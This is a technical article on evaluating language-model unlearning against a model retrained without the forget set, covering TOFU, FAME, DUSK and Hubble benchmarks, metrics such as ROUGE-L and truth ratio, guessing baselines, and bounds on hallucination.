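# The never-trained model as the behavioral reference for language model unlearning

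## What the never-trained model is and why unlearning is measured against it

Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on some of its data. Researchers apply an unlearning method to the original model, which was trained on all the data, to get the unlearned model. To test whether unlearning worked in a language model, they usually train another model in the same way on everything except the unwanted data, and check whether the unlearned model behaves like it. This other model is the never-trained model, which papers also call the retrained, retain, gold or oracle model.

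A language model's weights are numbers that start out random. Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts them over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) so that the model gives a higher probability to whichever token comes next. The weights come to encode facts in the process because facts make the next token easier to predict. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Post-training later turns the text predictor into an assistant and affects, among other things, when it replies that it does not know. No single weight holds a single document, and every adjustment depends on all the earlier ones, so deleting a document from the training data does not change a model already trained on it.

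Requests to forget come largely from privacy and copyright law. European law gives people a right to have personal data erased. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI 15 million euros in 2024, a decision later set aside after a court challenge, and that several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that most requests in the research literature name particular texts. When a request concerns a whole person or book, researchers usually collect texts about that person or book and treat them as the data to remove.

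### Exact and approximate unlearning

Let $D$ be all the training data. The forget set $F$ is the part of $D$ whose influence should be removed, and the retain set $D \setminus F$ is the rest. Let $\mathrm{Train}(\cdot)$ be the whole training procedure, which takes data and returns a model. The procedure is random because the starting weights, the order of the documents and the timing of parallel processors vary between runs, so training twice on the same data gives two different models. The never-trained model is therefore one draw from the distribution of models that $\mathrm{Train}(D \setminus F)$ can produce.

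Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, who want to reserve the word "unlearning" for this standard, set out the two usual definitions. Let $\Theta'$ be the unlearned model, $\Theta_R$ the never-trained model, and $\mathcal{L}(\cdot)$ the distribution of each over the randomness in training and unlearning. Exact unlearning requires

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R).$$

Approximate unlearning requires only that the two distributions lie within a tolerance $\tau$ of each other, on some chosen measure of distance:

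$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'), \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau.$$

Suppose training without $F$ produces models that give an author's birth year as 1968 in 70% of runs and as 1975 in the other 30%. An exact method has to reproduce those proportions and everything else about the models, so a method whose models always answer 1968 is not exact. If the distance is the largest gap in the probability of any outcome, that method differs by 0.3 on this question, so it passes here at $\tau = 0.3$ and fails at $\tau = 0.1$.

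A popular alternative is based on differential privacy, a theory of how much one person's record can affect a result. It requires that the probability of any outcome under either distribution be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its probability under the other, plus $\delta$. In the example, $\delta$ has to be at least 0.3 whatever the value of $\varepsilon$, because the method never produces a model that answers 1975.

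The distance can be measured over weights or over behavior. To measure it over behavior, one fixes a distribution of prompts and a rule for choosing words from the model's probabilities, then compares the outputs. Nearly all work on large models has to compare behavior, which is a weaker test than it may look, because two models can agree on four hundred questions and differ on the next one. Xu and colleagues point out that exact unlearning means equal distributions over parameters, "not agreement on a finite prompt set".

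### Where the standard came from

The standard is older than large language models. In *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015), Cao and Yang studied recommendation engines, spam filters and malware detectors, where the unwanted data might be a customer's purchases or samples planted by an attacker. They called unlearning complete if, for every possible input, the unlearned system gave the same prediction as a system retrained from scratch without that data. In practice they measured the share of test inputs on which the two agreed, and reported 100% for three systems and 99.4% for a spam filter. A wrong prediction counted as agreement if both systems made it. Because retraining is random, the unlearned system only had to match one of the systems that retraining might have produced.

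Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, set a stricter standard that compares whole distributions. The method above that always yields 1968 meets Cao and Yang's definition on that question but fails this one. They argued that a finished model's weights prove little about its training data, because two models with different weights may come from the same data, and two models trained on different data may end up with the same weights. The data's owner therefore has to look to the procedure for assurance, and retraining from scratch without the data serves, in their word, as a "certificate" of removal. They also tried to reduce the computation needed for retraining by splitting the data into shards, training a separate model on each and combining the models' votes, so that a deletion requires retraining only one small model. This keeps the guarantee, but the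 sharding has to be in place before training starts.

The never-trained model is appealing as a standard partly because researchers don't have to decide what a good answer is. A language model asked about an author whose biography has been removed could refuse, guess or name another author's books. Qiu and colleagues find that researchers disagree about which behavior is right. Some want the model merely to avoid the removed content, some want it to say "I don't know", and others want whatever a retrained model would produce, even a particular wrong answer. The last group can find the target answer by training that model and checking its output. The comparison also detects methods that make a model forget too much. As Yoon and colleagues note, a never-trained model may well get an answer partly right. A model that refuses every question then scores as more forgetful than one that never had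 the data.

Comparing against a never-trained model still requires judgment, because someone has to choose the forget set, the training procedure and the distance measure. It also requires retraining, which Qiu and colleagues consider generally infeasible for large language models because there is so much training data and outside auditors cannot obtain it. They instead use a looser goal, that the model should no longer memorize the removed content and should preserve the rest. This goal is easier to test but does not specify what the model should output.

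### Fine-tuning references and pretraining references

Researchers have built two different kinds of never-trained language models. For a pretraining reference, they train a model from random weights on a corpus with the forget set removed. For a fine-tuning reference, they fine-tune an existing base model on only the retain part of a small added dataset. In the second case, the original model is the same base model fine-tuned on the whole dataset.

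Most published references are fine-tuning references, and the obvious reason is compute. A pretraining reference takes a full pretraining run for each forget set. By contrast, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) describe a 15-minute turnaround with a one-billion-weight model in *OpenUnlearning*, a shared software framework for unlearning experiments. They trained 60 models to test their metrics, 30 with the target facts and 30 without.

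Control matters as much as cost. The pretraining data of many leading models is secret, and even with an open corpus it is hard to find every document that mentions a given person. With an added dataset the experimenter knows exactly what went in, and can check that the original model learned it; a model cannot show forgetting of something it never knew. Of the 18 unlearning benchmarks that Qiu and colleagues tabulate, 11 fine-tune the data in first. (One of the 11 is a Harry Potter task that Dorna and colleagues class the other way, as working on an off-the-shelf model.)

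A fine-tuning reference has still been through all of pretraining, so it is "never-trained" only with respect to the added dataset. If that dataset consists of real news articles or a famous novel, the base model may already have been trained on the same material.

### TOFU

The best-known fine-tuning reference avoids that problem by using invented people. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictitious authors, each with 20 question-answer pairs, for 4,000 pairs in all. A first attempt with 50 authors produced suspiciously uniform profiles. Birth years clustered around 1975, birthdays often fell in August, and book titles were full of "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers". Such patterns would have carried over from GPT-4's training data, so the researchers fixed details such as birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance,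 and took words for the book titles from a database of real titles.

They then fine-tuned two base models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, on the full set for five passes. The forget set is 1%, 5% or 10% of the data, meaning 2, 10 or 20 authors. For each size, they also fine-tuned the same base model on only the remaining authors, and they judge unlearning against this never-trained model. Later benchmarks have copied this design. For example, *FAME* (2025), a multilingual benchmark built on invented actors, trains a "Gold" model on the retain set alone and ranks methods by how close they come to it.

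### ROUGE-L and the truth ratio

Two measurements from TOFU recur throughout the literature. One of them, ROUGE-L, compares the model's written answer with a reference answer. TOFU uses the recall form, which takes the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both answers, allowing gaps, and divides its length by the length of the reference answer.

One TOFU question is about the genre an invented author writes in, and its ten-word reference answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". When an answer is scored by the fraction of these words it contains, the same sentence ending in "Romance" scores 0.8 even though it is wrong. The correct reply "Historical Fiction" scores 0.2 because it contains only two of the ten words.

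Scores well above zero are therefore normal for a model with no knowledge of the authors. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on samples from TOFU before fine-tuning on the dataset and 0.98 afterwards, while Phi-1.5 rose from 0.44 to 0.87. Dorna and colleagues compared the ROUGE scores of their 30 informed models with those of their 30 uninformed ones. A randomly chosen informed model outscored a randomly chosen uninformed one about 79% of the time, versus 50% by chance.

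The truth ratio ignores what the model writes and looks at the probabilities underneath. It is the likelihood the model gives the correct answer, divided by the average likelihood it gives plausible wrong ones. Long answers have lower probabilities simply because they are long, so each likelihood is first adjusted by taking the $n$-th root for an answer of $n$ tokens:

$$\text{truth ratio} = \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{question})^{1/n}}{\text{average over wrong answers of } P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{question})^{1/n}}$$

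TOFU uses a paraphrase as the correct answer because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data. Each question also has five wrong answers, which keep the paraphrase's form but change the fact. If a four-token correct answer has a total probability of 0.0256, its length-adjusted likelihood is the fourth root, 0.4. If the wrong answers have adjusted likelihoods of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, their average is 0.2. The truth ratio is then 0.4 / 0.2 = 2, which means the correct answer is twice as likely per token as the wrong answers are on average.

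Some papers invert this fraction, so a reader who misses the difference will read results backwards. Maini and colleagues divide the likelihood of wrong answers by that of the right answer, so a lower number means more knowledge. *GROM* (2026) keeps that direction but takes a geometric mean of the wrong answers, which changes the figure slightly. Dorna and colleagues divide the right answer's likelihood by the sum of right and wrong, so a higher number means more knowledge. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) also describes a normalized comparison of correct with incorrect answers, but credits it to TOFU. For questions the model should still be able to answer, TOFU subtracts its ratio from one and sets negative results to zero, as does *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026).

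| Form | Value in the example | Value if the model has no preference | As knowledge grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right over wrong | 2 | 1 | rises |
| Wrong over right | 0.5 | 1 | falls |
| Right over right plus wrong | 0.67 | 0.5 | rises |
| One minus wrong over right, at least zero | 0.5 | 0 | rises |

A reported 0.5 can thus mean that the model favors the correct answer two to one, or that it has no preference at all.

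In theory, a model that never learned a fact should assign about equal probability to right and wrong answers about it, which gives a truth ratio near 1. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that a model damaged by unlearning until it produces gibberish may also rate all answers as equally improbable and so match the never-trained model on this measure, so they report general ability alongside it. They also use a statistical test to compare the truth ratios of the unlearned and never-trained models across the whole forget set, instead of expecting a value of 1 on each question.

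TOFU's invented authors stand in for a private person mentioned in a single Wikipedia article. For such a person, it is fairly clear which document to leave out of training, and the open question is how the resulting model answers questions about them. But former presidents and pop stars appear throughout the training data, and Maini and colleagues ask what it would even mean to forget them. It is far from obvious that every request to forget specifies a single never-trained model.

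## Correct answers guessed from the question and the name

Someone who had never heard of an author called Hsiao Yun-Hwa would probably guess that the author was born in Taiwan or China. A never-trained model does something similar. Its training data contains nothing about the person, but it still assigns a probability to every possible next word. Those probabilities depend on the rest of the question and on the people its training data does describe, and the most likely answer is sometimes correct.

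How often this happens depends on the cues. A cue is anything in the question that makes one answer likelier without knowledge of the person. Let $P(c)$ be the share of questions that contain a given set of cues $c$, and let $P(a \mid c)$ be the share of those questions to which $a$ is the correct answer. Someone who knows these shares, but nothing about the individuals, does best by always giving the commonest answer for the cues. The fraction of questions this strategy gets right is the guessing baseline:

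$$b = \sum_c P(c)\,\max_a P(a \mid c).$$

Suppose half the authors in a dataset have Japanese names and half have German ones. Of the Japanese authors, 30% were born in Tokyo, and of the German authors, 20% were born in Berlin. A guesser who always answers "Tokyo" is right 15% of the time, while one who answers "Tokyo" for Japanese names and "Berlin" for German ones is right 25% of the time. For an ideal guesser, an extra cue can raise the baseline $b$ but not lower it. A real model may fall short of $b$ because it has learned the shares imperfectly, or may beat it by luck on a small set of questions.

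### Cues in names and questions

Names are a strong cue in invented datasets because of how researchers build the datasets. For TOFU, Maini and colleagues told GPT-4 to make up each author's name from the birthplace, gender and birth year, so a model that has learned which names go with which places can guess the birthplace from the name. *FAME* takes its actors' names from a software library of typical names in five languages, and their birthplaces from lists of cities. The list for Spanish actors includes only cities in Spain, so a Spanish name rules out Mexico and Argentina.

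A name can suggest much more than a birthplace. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built DUSK, a benchmark of invented professors, by giving GPT-4 a country and a few other details and letting it make up the rest. One is Professor Tadao Miyashimizu, whose hobby is ikebana, the Japanese art of flower arranging. A model is more likely to guess his hobby correctly than that of a real Japanese professor, since most real ones presumably have other hobbies, while GPT-4 and the model under test both learned from web text and probably reproduce its stereotypes.

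Questions also reveal facts. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) includes a TOFU question about which of Edward Patrick Sullivan's books most clearly shows the influence of his father's work as a radiologist. The question reveals the father's job and that Sullivan has written more than one book. The correct title is "Nell: A Tale of Emerald Isle". The paper's never-trained model answered "The X-Ray of Shadows", apparently invented to suit a radiologist's son. The title is wrong, but the rest of the model's sentence repeats the question. Of the 38 words in the reference answer, 14 appear in the same order in the model's answer, for a ROUGE-L recall of 0.37.

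On yes/no questions the baseline is at least 50%, since either "yes" or "no" must be right at least half the time. It is usually higher because one answer is more common. For example, most novels never become films, so "no" is a good guess when someone asks whether a little-known author's work has been filmed.

A fine-tuning reference also has the advantage of having trained on many similar profiles. When TOFU's forget set is 20 authors, the never-trained model has still trained on 3,600 question-answer pairs about the other 180. From these it has learned to answer in full sentences that repeat the author's name, often with warm remarks about rich narratives or the influence of the parents' jobs.

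Training on profiles of other authors does seem to change how a model rates answers about people it was never trained on. Maini and colleagues compared never-trained Llama-2-7B models with the base model before any fine-tuning, using truth ratios on the forget questions, and concluded that the two were indistinguishable. But with 20 forgotten authors, their test gave a p-value of 0.003, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise about 0.3% of the time if there were no real difference. The p-value was 0.03 with 10 authors and 0.17 with two, where there were only 40 questions to compare. The test doesn't show whether the profiles make the right answers more likely.

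### Skewed answers and the guessing baseline

Answers about invented people can be far easier to guess than answers about real people, because the language models that write the invented profiles repeat themselves. When Jeung and colleagues first had GPT-4 write profiles of fictional professors, it gave 2010 as the graduation year in nearly 40% of them. (Their appendix labels this value as the year of employment.) It also made too many of the professors Canadian, which skewed their birthplaces and universities.

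Suppose the researchers had kept that draft of 120 professors and made 12 of them the forget set. A model fine-tuned on the other 108 would learn that 2010 is by far the most common year. If it answered "2010" for each of the 12 held-out professors, it would get 4.8 of them right on average, or 40%, with no information about any of them.

The same model can score 40% or 19%, depending on how it picks each word. TOFU always takes the likeliest next word, which produces the 40%. A model that instead samples years in proportion to their frequency outputs "2010" only 40% of the time and is right in 40% of those cases, which contributes 16%. If the remaining professors are spread evenly over 12 other years at 5% each, correct guesses for those years add $12 \times 0.05^2$, or 3%, for a total of 19%.

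Once the baseline is known, it can help to estimate how much a model really knows. Suppose a model knows a fraction $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest with success rate $b$. Its accuracy is then $A = k + (1-k)b$, so

$$k = \frac{A-b}{1-b}.$$

With a baseline of 40%, an unlearned model that scores 70% still knows about half the answers, and one that scores 40% may know none of them. A score of 0% gives a negative $k$, so the assumption that the model either knows the answer or guesses must be wrong. A model that didn't know the answers would still sometimes say "2010" in such a dataset, so one that never does may be refusing to answer, producing nonsense, or avoiding the right answer.

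Jeung and colleagues corrected the skew over four rounds of prompt changes, partly by drawing years evenly from a range and writing them into the prompt. With 30 equally common years, the baseline drops to about 3%, or 0.4 of the 12 professors on average.

*FAME* measured the same problem by comparing the entropy of details in two sets of 50 actors per language. A language model freely chose the details in one set, and those in the other came from lists or random draws. Entropy is the average of $-\log_2 p$ over the values, where $p$ is each value's share. This average can't be smaller than $-\log_2$ of the largest share, so the most common value in a sample with entropy $H$ has a share of at least $2^{-H}$. For German birthplaces, the entropy was 2.9 bits with free choice and 3.4 bits with lists, so someone who always named the most common city would be right at least 13% of the time in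 the first case and at least 9% in the second. Lists helped much more with names. Only 42% of the names were distinct among the freely invented German actors, compared with 100% among those drawn from the library.

### A never-trained model that appears to leak

In *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) came across the effect while testing an unlearning method called CURE. They used Llama-3.1-8B and the 400 questions in TOFU's largest forget set. They also had GPT-4o write five indirect versions of each question that left out the author's name, exact dates, places and family roles. For example, a question about the job of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father might become one about the father of a Taiwanese author of leadership books.

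They then had GPT-4o judge whether each response leaked information from the correct answer, and took a majority vote over repeated judgments.

| Model | Leakage on direct questions | Leakage on indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.25% | 15.60% |
| Never-trained | 23.75% | 3.60% |

On the direct questions, the judge found leaks in 95 of the 400 answers from a model never trained on any of the 20 authors.

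The judge was instructed to count an answer as a leak only if it contained a specific fact that matched the correct answer, was unlikely to be guessed from the question, and could not plausibly have come from a model that hadn't seen the answer. The never-trained model had not seen any of the answers, so its true leakage rate is zero and all 95 leak verdicts are mistakes. In some cases the judge presumably mistook a lucky guess for memory, and in others it counted a vague resemblance that its instructions exclude. The 23.75% rate therefore measures guessing and judge error together.

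The instructions for borderline cases may have contributed, because a correct guess meets the conditions for both "no" and "yes". The judge was told to answer "no" if a model could reasonably have written the response from the question alone, but "yes" if any fact in the response matched the correct answer.

The four examples that Kim and colleagues print show where some of the matches come from:

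- Asked what inspiration Elvin Mammadov drew from his home city, Baku, the never-trained model mentioned the city's rich history, diverse culture and lively atmosphere. The reference answer has rich culture, historical richness and bustling life. Almost any old capital would fit either description, and neither contains a fact about Mammadov beyond what the question already said.
- Asked whether Aysha Al-Hashim had ever tried genres other than "Love Inspired", it correctly named historical fiction. The wording invites a "yes", and historical fiction is a natural second genre for a romance writer. The model added that she drew on knowledge from her parents' professions, which is typical of TOFU's house style.
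- Asked whether anyone had adapted Adib Jarrah's work for the screen, it correctly said no. It went on to praise the books' "layered narratives" and suggest that an adaptation might come later. The reference answer does much the same, with "rich narratives".
- Asked what Hsiao Yun-Hwa identifies as in terms of gender, it answered that Hsiao is a member of the LGBTQ+ community, as in the reference answer.

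The Hsiao example is the hardest to attribute to chance. Membership of the LGBTQ+ community is an odd answer to a question about gender, so a model that gives it has probably learned a pattern in the dataset. The phrase "identify as" is a cue, and the retained profiles may contain similar exchanges. Kim and colleagues suspect that the correct answers in general come from the similarity between retained and forgotten profiles. The Baku example looks more like an error by the judge, which was instructed to ignore generalizations. Four chosen examples can't show how many of the 95 each explanation accounts for, but none of the four contains a private person's name, a book title, a date or a parent's job, which the judge's instructions listed as typical leaks.

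The never-trained model would not have produced most of the correct answers. Kim and colleagues scored each model's responses by the likelihood the never-trained model assigned to their opening, averaged per token. On direct questions, the never-trained model's own answers scored 0.86, while the original model's answers, nearly all correct, scored 0.12. Lu and colleagues found that the likelihood their never-trained model assigned to the correct answer varied widely across TOFU questions. An average leakage rate combines questions that range from almost impossible to get wrong to almost impossible to get right.

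The indirect questions remove most of the cues, and the never-trained model's rate falls to 3.6%. But the original model's rate also falls steeply, because many of the indirect questions don't identify anyone. For example, the original model had learned that Mammadov's father is a paramedic. Asked about the father of an unnamed Azerbaijani or prize-winning writer, it answered librarian twice and roofer, psychiatrist and paramedic once each. A model can therefore score low on such a question because the question doesn't identify the right person.

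The direct questions also make some unlearning methods look better than they are. Six of the seven methods in the comparison scored between 0% and 12.75% on them, below the never-trained model. One was RMU, which disrupts a model's internal representations of the forget set. It leaked on 4% of direct questions and 14.55% of indirect ones, almost as many indirect ones as the original model did. It had stopped answering questions that contained the names, but it retained most of the knowledge.

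CURE scored 2.25% on direct questions. It compares a draft answer with a stored list of the facts to be removed and rewrites the draft if they overlap. For the Baku question, it replaced the draft with an answer about nightlife, "bustling markets" and architecture. A never-trained model has no such list, so nothing stops it from giving the obvious reply. Kim and colleagues accept this difference and argue that preventing disclosure is the more practical goal.

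### Overlap scores for people the model has never seen

Most benchmarks score answers by word overlap instead of using a judge, so an answer gets credit for matching the house style as well as for guessing correctly. The table shows scores on forget-set questions when the forget set contains all the data about each person in it. FAME uses SacreBLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and depends on how many words and short phrases the model's answer shares with the reference answer.

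| Benchmark and model | Measure | Original | Never-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, Llama-2-7B | ROUGE-L recall | 0.908 | 0.381 |
| TOFU, Qwen3-8B | ROUGE-L recall | 0.848 | 0.375 |
| FAME, Llama-3.2-1B | SacreBLEU | 79.5 | 29.2 |
| FAME, Llama-3.2-3B | SacreBLEU | 49.2 | 29.2 |

The TOFU scores come from Lu and colleagues. The average of 0.381 is close to the 0.37 for the answer that gave the wrong title for Sullivan's book, so an average at this level could come from answers with few or no correct facts. It is also slightly above the 0.36 that Maini and colleagues measured for Llama-2-7B before training on TOFU, although the two papers used different versions of the model and different samples of questions.

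As a check, FAME also set aside actors that neither the never-trained nor the original models had trained on. For these actors, the never-trained models had SacreBLEU scores of 28.6 and 27.8, and the original models 29.0 and 28.2. All four scores are within about a point and a half of the never-trained models' scores on the forget set. These models therefore score about 28 or 29 on people they haven't trained on. In a second version of the experiment, FAME removed individual facts but left others about the same person in the training data. The never-trained models scored 31.3 and 29.6 on the removed facts, so training on other facts about a person seems to have raised scores little.

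Two answers printed in *FAME* show how a never-trained model can match part of a reference answer. Monica Hughes was born on 1987-03-21, and the model gave 1984-07-26, but every word before the date matches the reference. Siegrun Hettner-Ritter lives at Lustgartenstraße 128 in Berlin, and the model gave Amalienstraße 469, also in Berlin, with a postcode that shares its first three digits with the real one. *FAME* correctly counts this address as wrong, but a test of the city alone would have counted the answer as correct.

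The probabilities that never-trained models assign to answers also suggest that they favor correct ones. Lu and colleagues report average truth ratios of 0.669 and 0.537 for their two never-trained models on TOFU. If these ratios divide the probability of wrong answers by that of correct ones, as TOFU's do, both models favored the correct answers without having seen them. The models may have guessed, or GPT-4's altered answers may read slightly less naturally than its paraphrases of the correct ones, so that a model could prefer the paraphrases on style alone.

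Short answers leave less room for correct guesses from the question and the name. DUSK's answers are one word or a short noun phrase, and its never-trained model scored 5.2 out of 100 on facts found only in the forget set.

### Which questions separate guessing from knowledge

The most careful separation of guessed answers from learned ones so far comes from pretraining. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from random weights on the same English text, but added extra material, including invented biographies, to the training data of one model in each pair. The other model is a pretraining reference for everything they added. Each biography has nine attributes, such as nationality, birthday and a random identifier. The researchers chose names to suit the nationality, so the name is a clue to nationality here too.

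They also chose at random how many copies of each item to insert, from none to 256. The items with no copies provide another baseline. The model trained on the insertions has learned their format but not those particular items, so comparing it with the untouched model on them isolates the effect of the format. Wei and colleagues report this comparison for the items that were benchmark questions. The model trained on the insertions did no better than the untouched one, apart from small gains on a trivia test and in some settings of a sentence-completion test, and it did worse on one reasoning test.

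The biography questions vary in how much context they include. A question about Dora Sloan's university might include only her name, her name and country (the United States), or both of those and her birthplace, Phoenix. After training on 16 copies of each biography, an eight-billion-parameter model recovered personal details almost perfectly with the most context and did much worse with the name alone. Context helps a model recall what it memorized, but it also makes guessing easier for a model that memorized nothing, since a person from Phoenix is more likely than most to have studied in Arizona. The name-only and full-context scores therefore need separate baselines.

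Wei and colleagues avoided this problem in another test by assigning usernames to chat transcripts at random, so that a username carried no information about the person. The models did little better than chance (10%) at picking which of ten personality descriptions belonged to a username. When they were given a description and had to pick from ten usernames, their best result was 34%, for chats that appeared 64 times in the training data. The accuracy above 10% must come from memory.

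*Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) applies similar reasoning to exam questions that leak into training data. It treats the accuracy of the Hubble model trained without the inserted questions as the true ability and tries to remove any gain from seeing the answers. It also notes that the paired models sometimes disagree on questions inserted into neither model's training data, so a single changed answer is weak evidence.

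The best test questions have answers drawn at random from a large set, with no connection to the name or the question's wording. FAME generates phone numbers, street addresses and birth dates this way. A birth date within a 30-year range is one of about 11,000 days, so one exact match is strong evidence of exposure, but a random guess has about a 3% chance of matching the year alone. Random identifiers are even better. Book titles also work well if the scorer checks only the title.

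Another option is to reverse the question by describing the person and asking for the name. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the original model produced the name Hsiao Yun-Hwa for all five indirect descriptions of a Taiwanese writer on leadership. A model that had never seen the name would be very unlikely to produce it even once.

One correct answer about a birthplace, a genre or a parent's job, or to a yes/no question, can't show whether a model still remembers a person, because the answer could be a guess. Many such answers together are still informative if they are compared with how often guesses are correct. That rate can be estimated by asking a never-trained model the same questions, or by asking similar questions about people left out of both training sets.

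## Invented answers and admissions of ignorance

The name Hsiao Yun-Hwa makes Taiwan a good guess for the author's birthplace but gives little clue to the father's job, which TOFU lists as civil engineer. A model that never trained on Hsiao's profile lacks this information, so it may name another job, reply that it doesn't know, or produce nonsense, depending on the rest of its training. A base model, which has only been pretrained, continues text. A model fine-tuned on TOFU's other authors has learned to answer questions about unfamiliar people with confidence. An assistant may have learned in post-training to decline such questions.

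### Base models

A base model given the words "The father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa is a" assigns a probability to every possible next word. In its training data, sentences like this nearly always continue with an occupation, so the most likely continuation is a common job. The model can also output "I don't know" if the preceding text makes that likely, as in an interview with someone who keeps giving that reply. But pretraining rewards the model for predicting what people wrote, and people rarely start a sentence about someone's father and then say they don't know his job.

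Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, measured how often such guesses are wrong. They trained models with 3 million to 1.6 billion weights from scratch on three-part facts, such as an album, the relation "has the track" and a song title. They held out every fact about some subjects, so the models were in effect never-trained models for those subjects. When asked to supply the third part of a held-out fact, every model was wrong at least half the time. The format had no way to express "unknown", so the models had to guess when they didn't know the answer. Training for twenty or more passes over the data brought errors on seen facts close to their minimum, but eventually raised errors on unseen ones.

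### A lower bound on errors about arbitrary facts

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a well-calibrated base model must make errors of this kind. They consider arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. Each question $c$ has one correct answer, picked at random from a set of possible answers and independently of all other questions. Each of the $N$ training examples pairs a question with either its correct answer or "I don't know", and each answer can be phrased in only one way.

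The singleton rate, $\mathrm{sr}$, is the number of questions that receive a real answer exactly once in the training data, divided by $N$. Suppose the model then gets questions in the same proportions as in training. With a probability of at least 99%, its error rate satisfies

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

Here $E_c$ is the set of wrong answers to question $c$, which has 364 members for a birthday. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model produces responses to which it gives a probability above $1/\min_c|E_c|$ and how often those responses occur in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because if the two frequencies differed, rescaling the model's probabilities would reduce its training loss.

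Suppose the data has 100 million examples about birthdays, and 20% of them are singletons. The second and third terms come to about 0.02, so a perfectly calibrated model gives a false birthday at least 18% of the time.

Although a model could memorize facts it saw only once, these facts set the error rate because they indicate how many facts the model has not seen at all. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the chance that the next item will be new is roughly the share of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once. If a fifth of the training examples are facts that appear only once, about a fifth of future questions will concern birthdays that never appeared in training. The model could avoid errors on these by always declining to answer, but it would then produce "I don't know" far more often than the training data does, and $\delta$ would be large.

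Kalai and colleagues also show that an efficient, perfectly calibrated algorithm can get close to the bound. Its error rate is at most

$$\mathrm{sr} - \frac{\mathrm{sr}}{\max_c|E_c| + 1} + \frac{13}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

For birthdays, the first two terms equal 364/365 of the singleton rate, as expected from an algorithm that memorizes its training data and guesses all other birthdays at random.

If a birthday never appeared in the training data, a guess is wrong 364 times out of 365, so the rate of false dates depends on how often the model guesses. If such questions in the training data are followed by a date 95% of the time and by "I don't know" the other 5%, a model that copies these proportions gives a false date about 94.7% of the time.

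The bound can't predict the answer to a single question, because it concerns an average over all questions. Deleting the only document with a person's birthday turns a fact seen once into a fact never seen, but it lowers both $N$ and the number of singletons by one, so the bound barely changes. The bound is also useless for small datasets. TOFU's never-trained model fine-tunes on as few as 3,600 question-answer pairs, for which the third term is 1.4, making the lower bound on the error rate negative. The assumption of random answers also fails when a name or question contains cues.

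Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version, which did not include questions or the option to decline to answer, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Miao and Kearns tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), and reduced false output by miscalibrating models in favor of well-learned facts. This fits the theory, under which errors are unavoidable only for calibrated models. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that looked up answers in a fixed database and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, but would be a poor model of its training text.

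### Fine-tuning on confident answers

A reference model made by fine-tuning has had extra training in how to respond to unfamiliar names. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that this training largely determines what the model makes up.

They start from the observation that fine-tuning works differently on familiar and unfamiliar questions. If the base model already associates a question with its answer, fine-tuning can build on the association. If it doesn't, the easier way to reduce the loss is to learn what kind of answer such questions usually get. Kang and colleagues call the result an intelligent "blind guess":

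$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the answer supplied with example $i$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. In ordinary fine-tuning, $P_{\text{unf}}$ is just the distribution of answers among the unfamiliar examples. The hypothesis is that a model falls back on it when a later question is unfamiliar.

To test this, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 7B on data that differed only in the answers to some of the questions. They measured how unfamiliar a trivia question was by sampling 12 answers from the base model and counting the wrong ones.

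- On a multiple-choice exam, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D for one copy. For another, they were half B and half C. As test questions became less familiar, the first copy's predictions approached an even spread and the second's approached half B and half C, whatever the right answer was.
- On trivia, one copy trained on the true answer to every question. It gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. A second copy trained on "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar questions, and increasingly gave that reply instead.
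- A third trivia copy trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but without the link to unfamiliarity. Its tendency to decline didn't change with the familiarity of the question.

The third copy is the most informative for unlearning because it shows that a model can be trained on many refusals and still not learn when to refuse.

TOFU's retain set is an extreme case of the first trivia condition. The authors in it are all invented, and so unfamiliar to the base model, yet the examples supply full, confident answers. A forget-set question, which GPT-4 wrote from the same prompt as the rest, shows the style. It is about what comes next in the career of an author called Raven Marais. The reference answer includes the caveat that such plans are "often kept under wraps", but still gives an interest in cinematic narratives from various cultures. Maini and colleagues wrote a hundred ways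 of saying "I don't know", but used them only for one of the unlearning methods they tested. The never-trained model learned from none of them. When asked about Hsiao's father, it should therefore name a job in a complete sentence.

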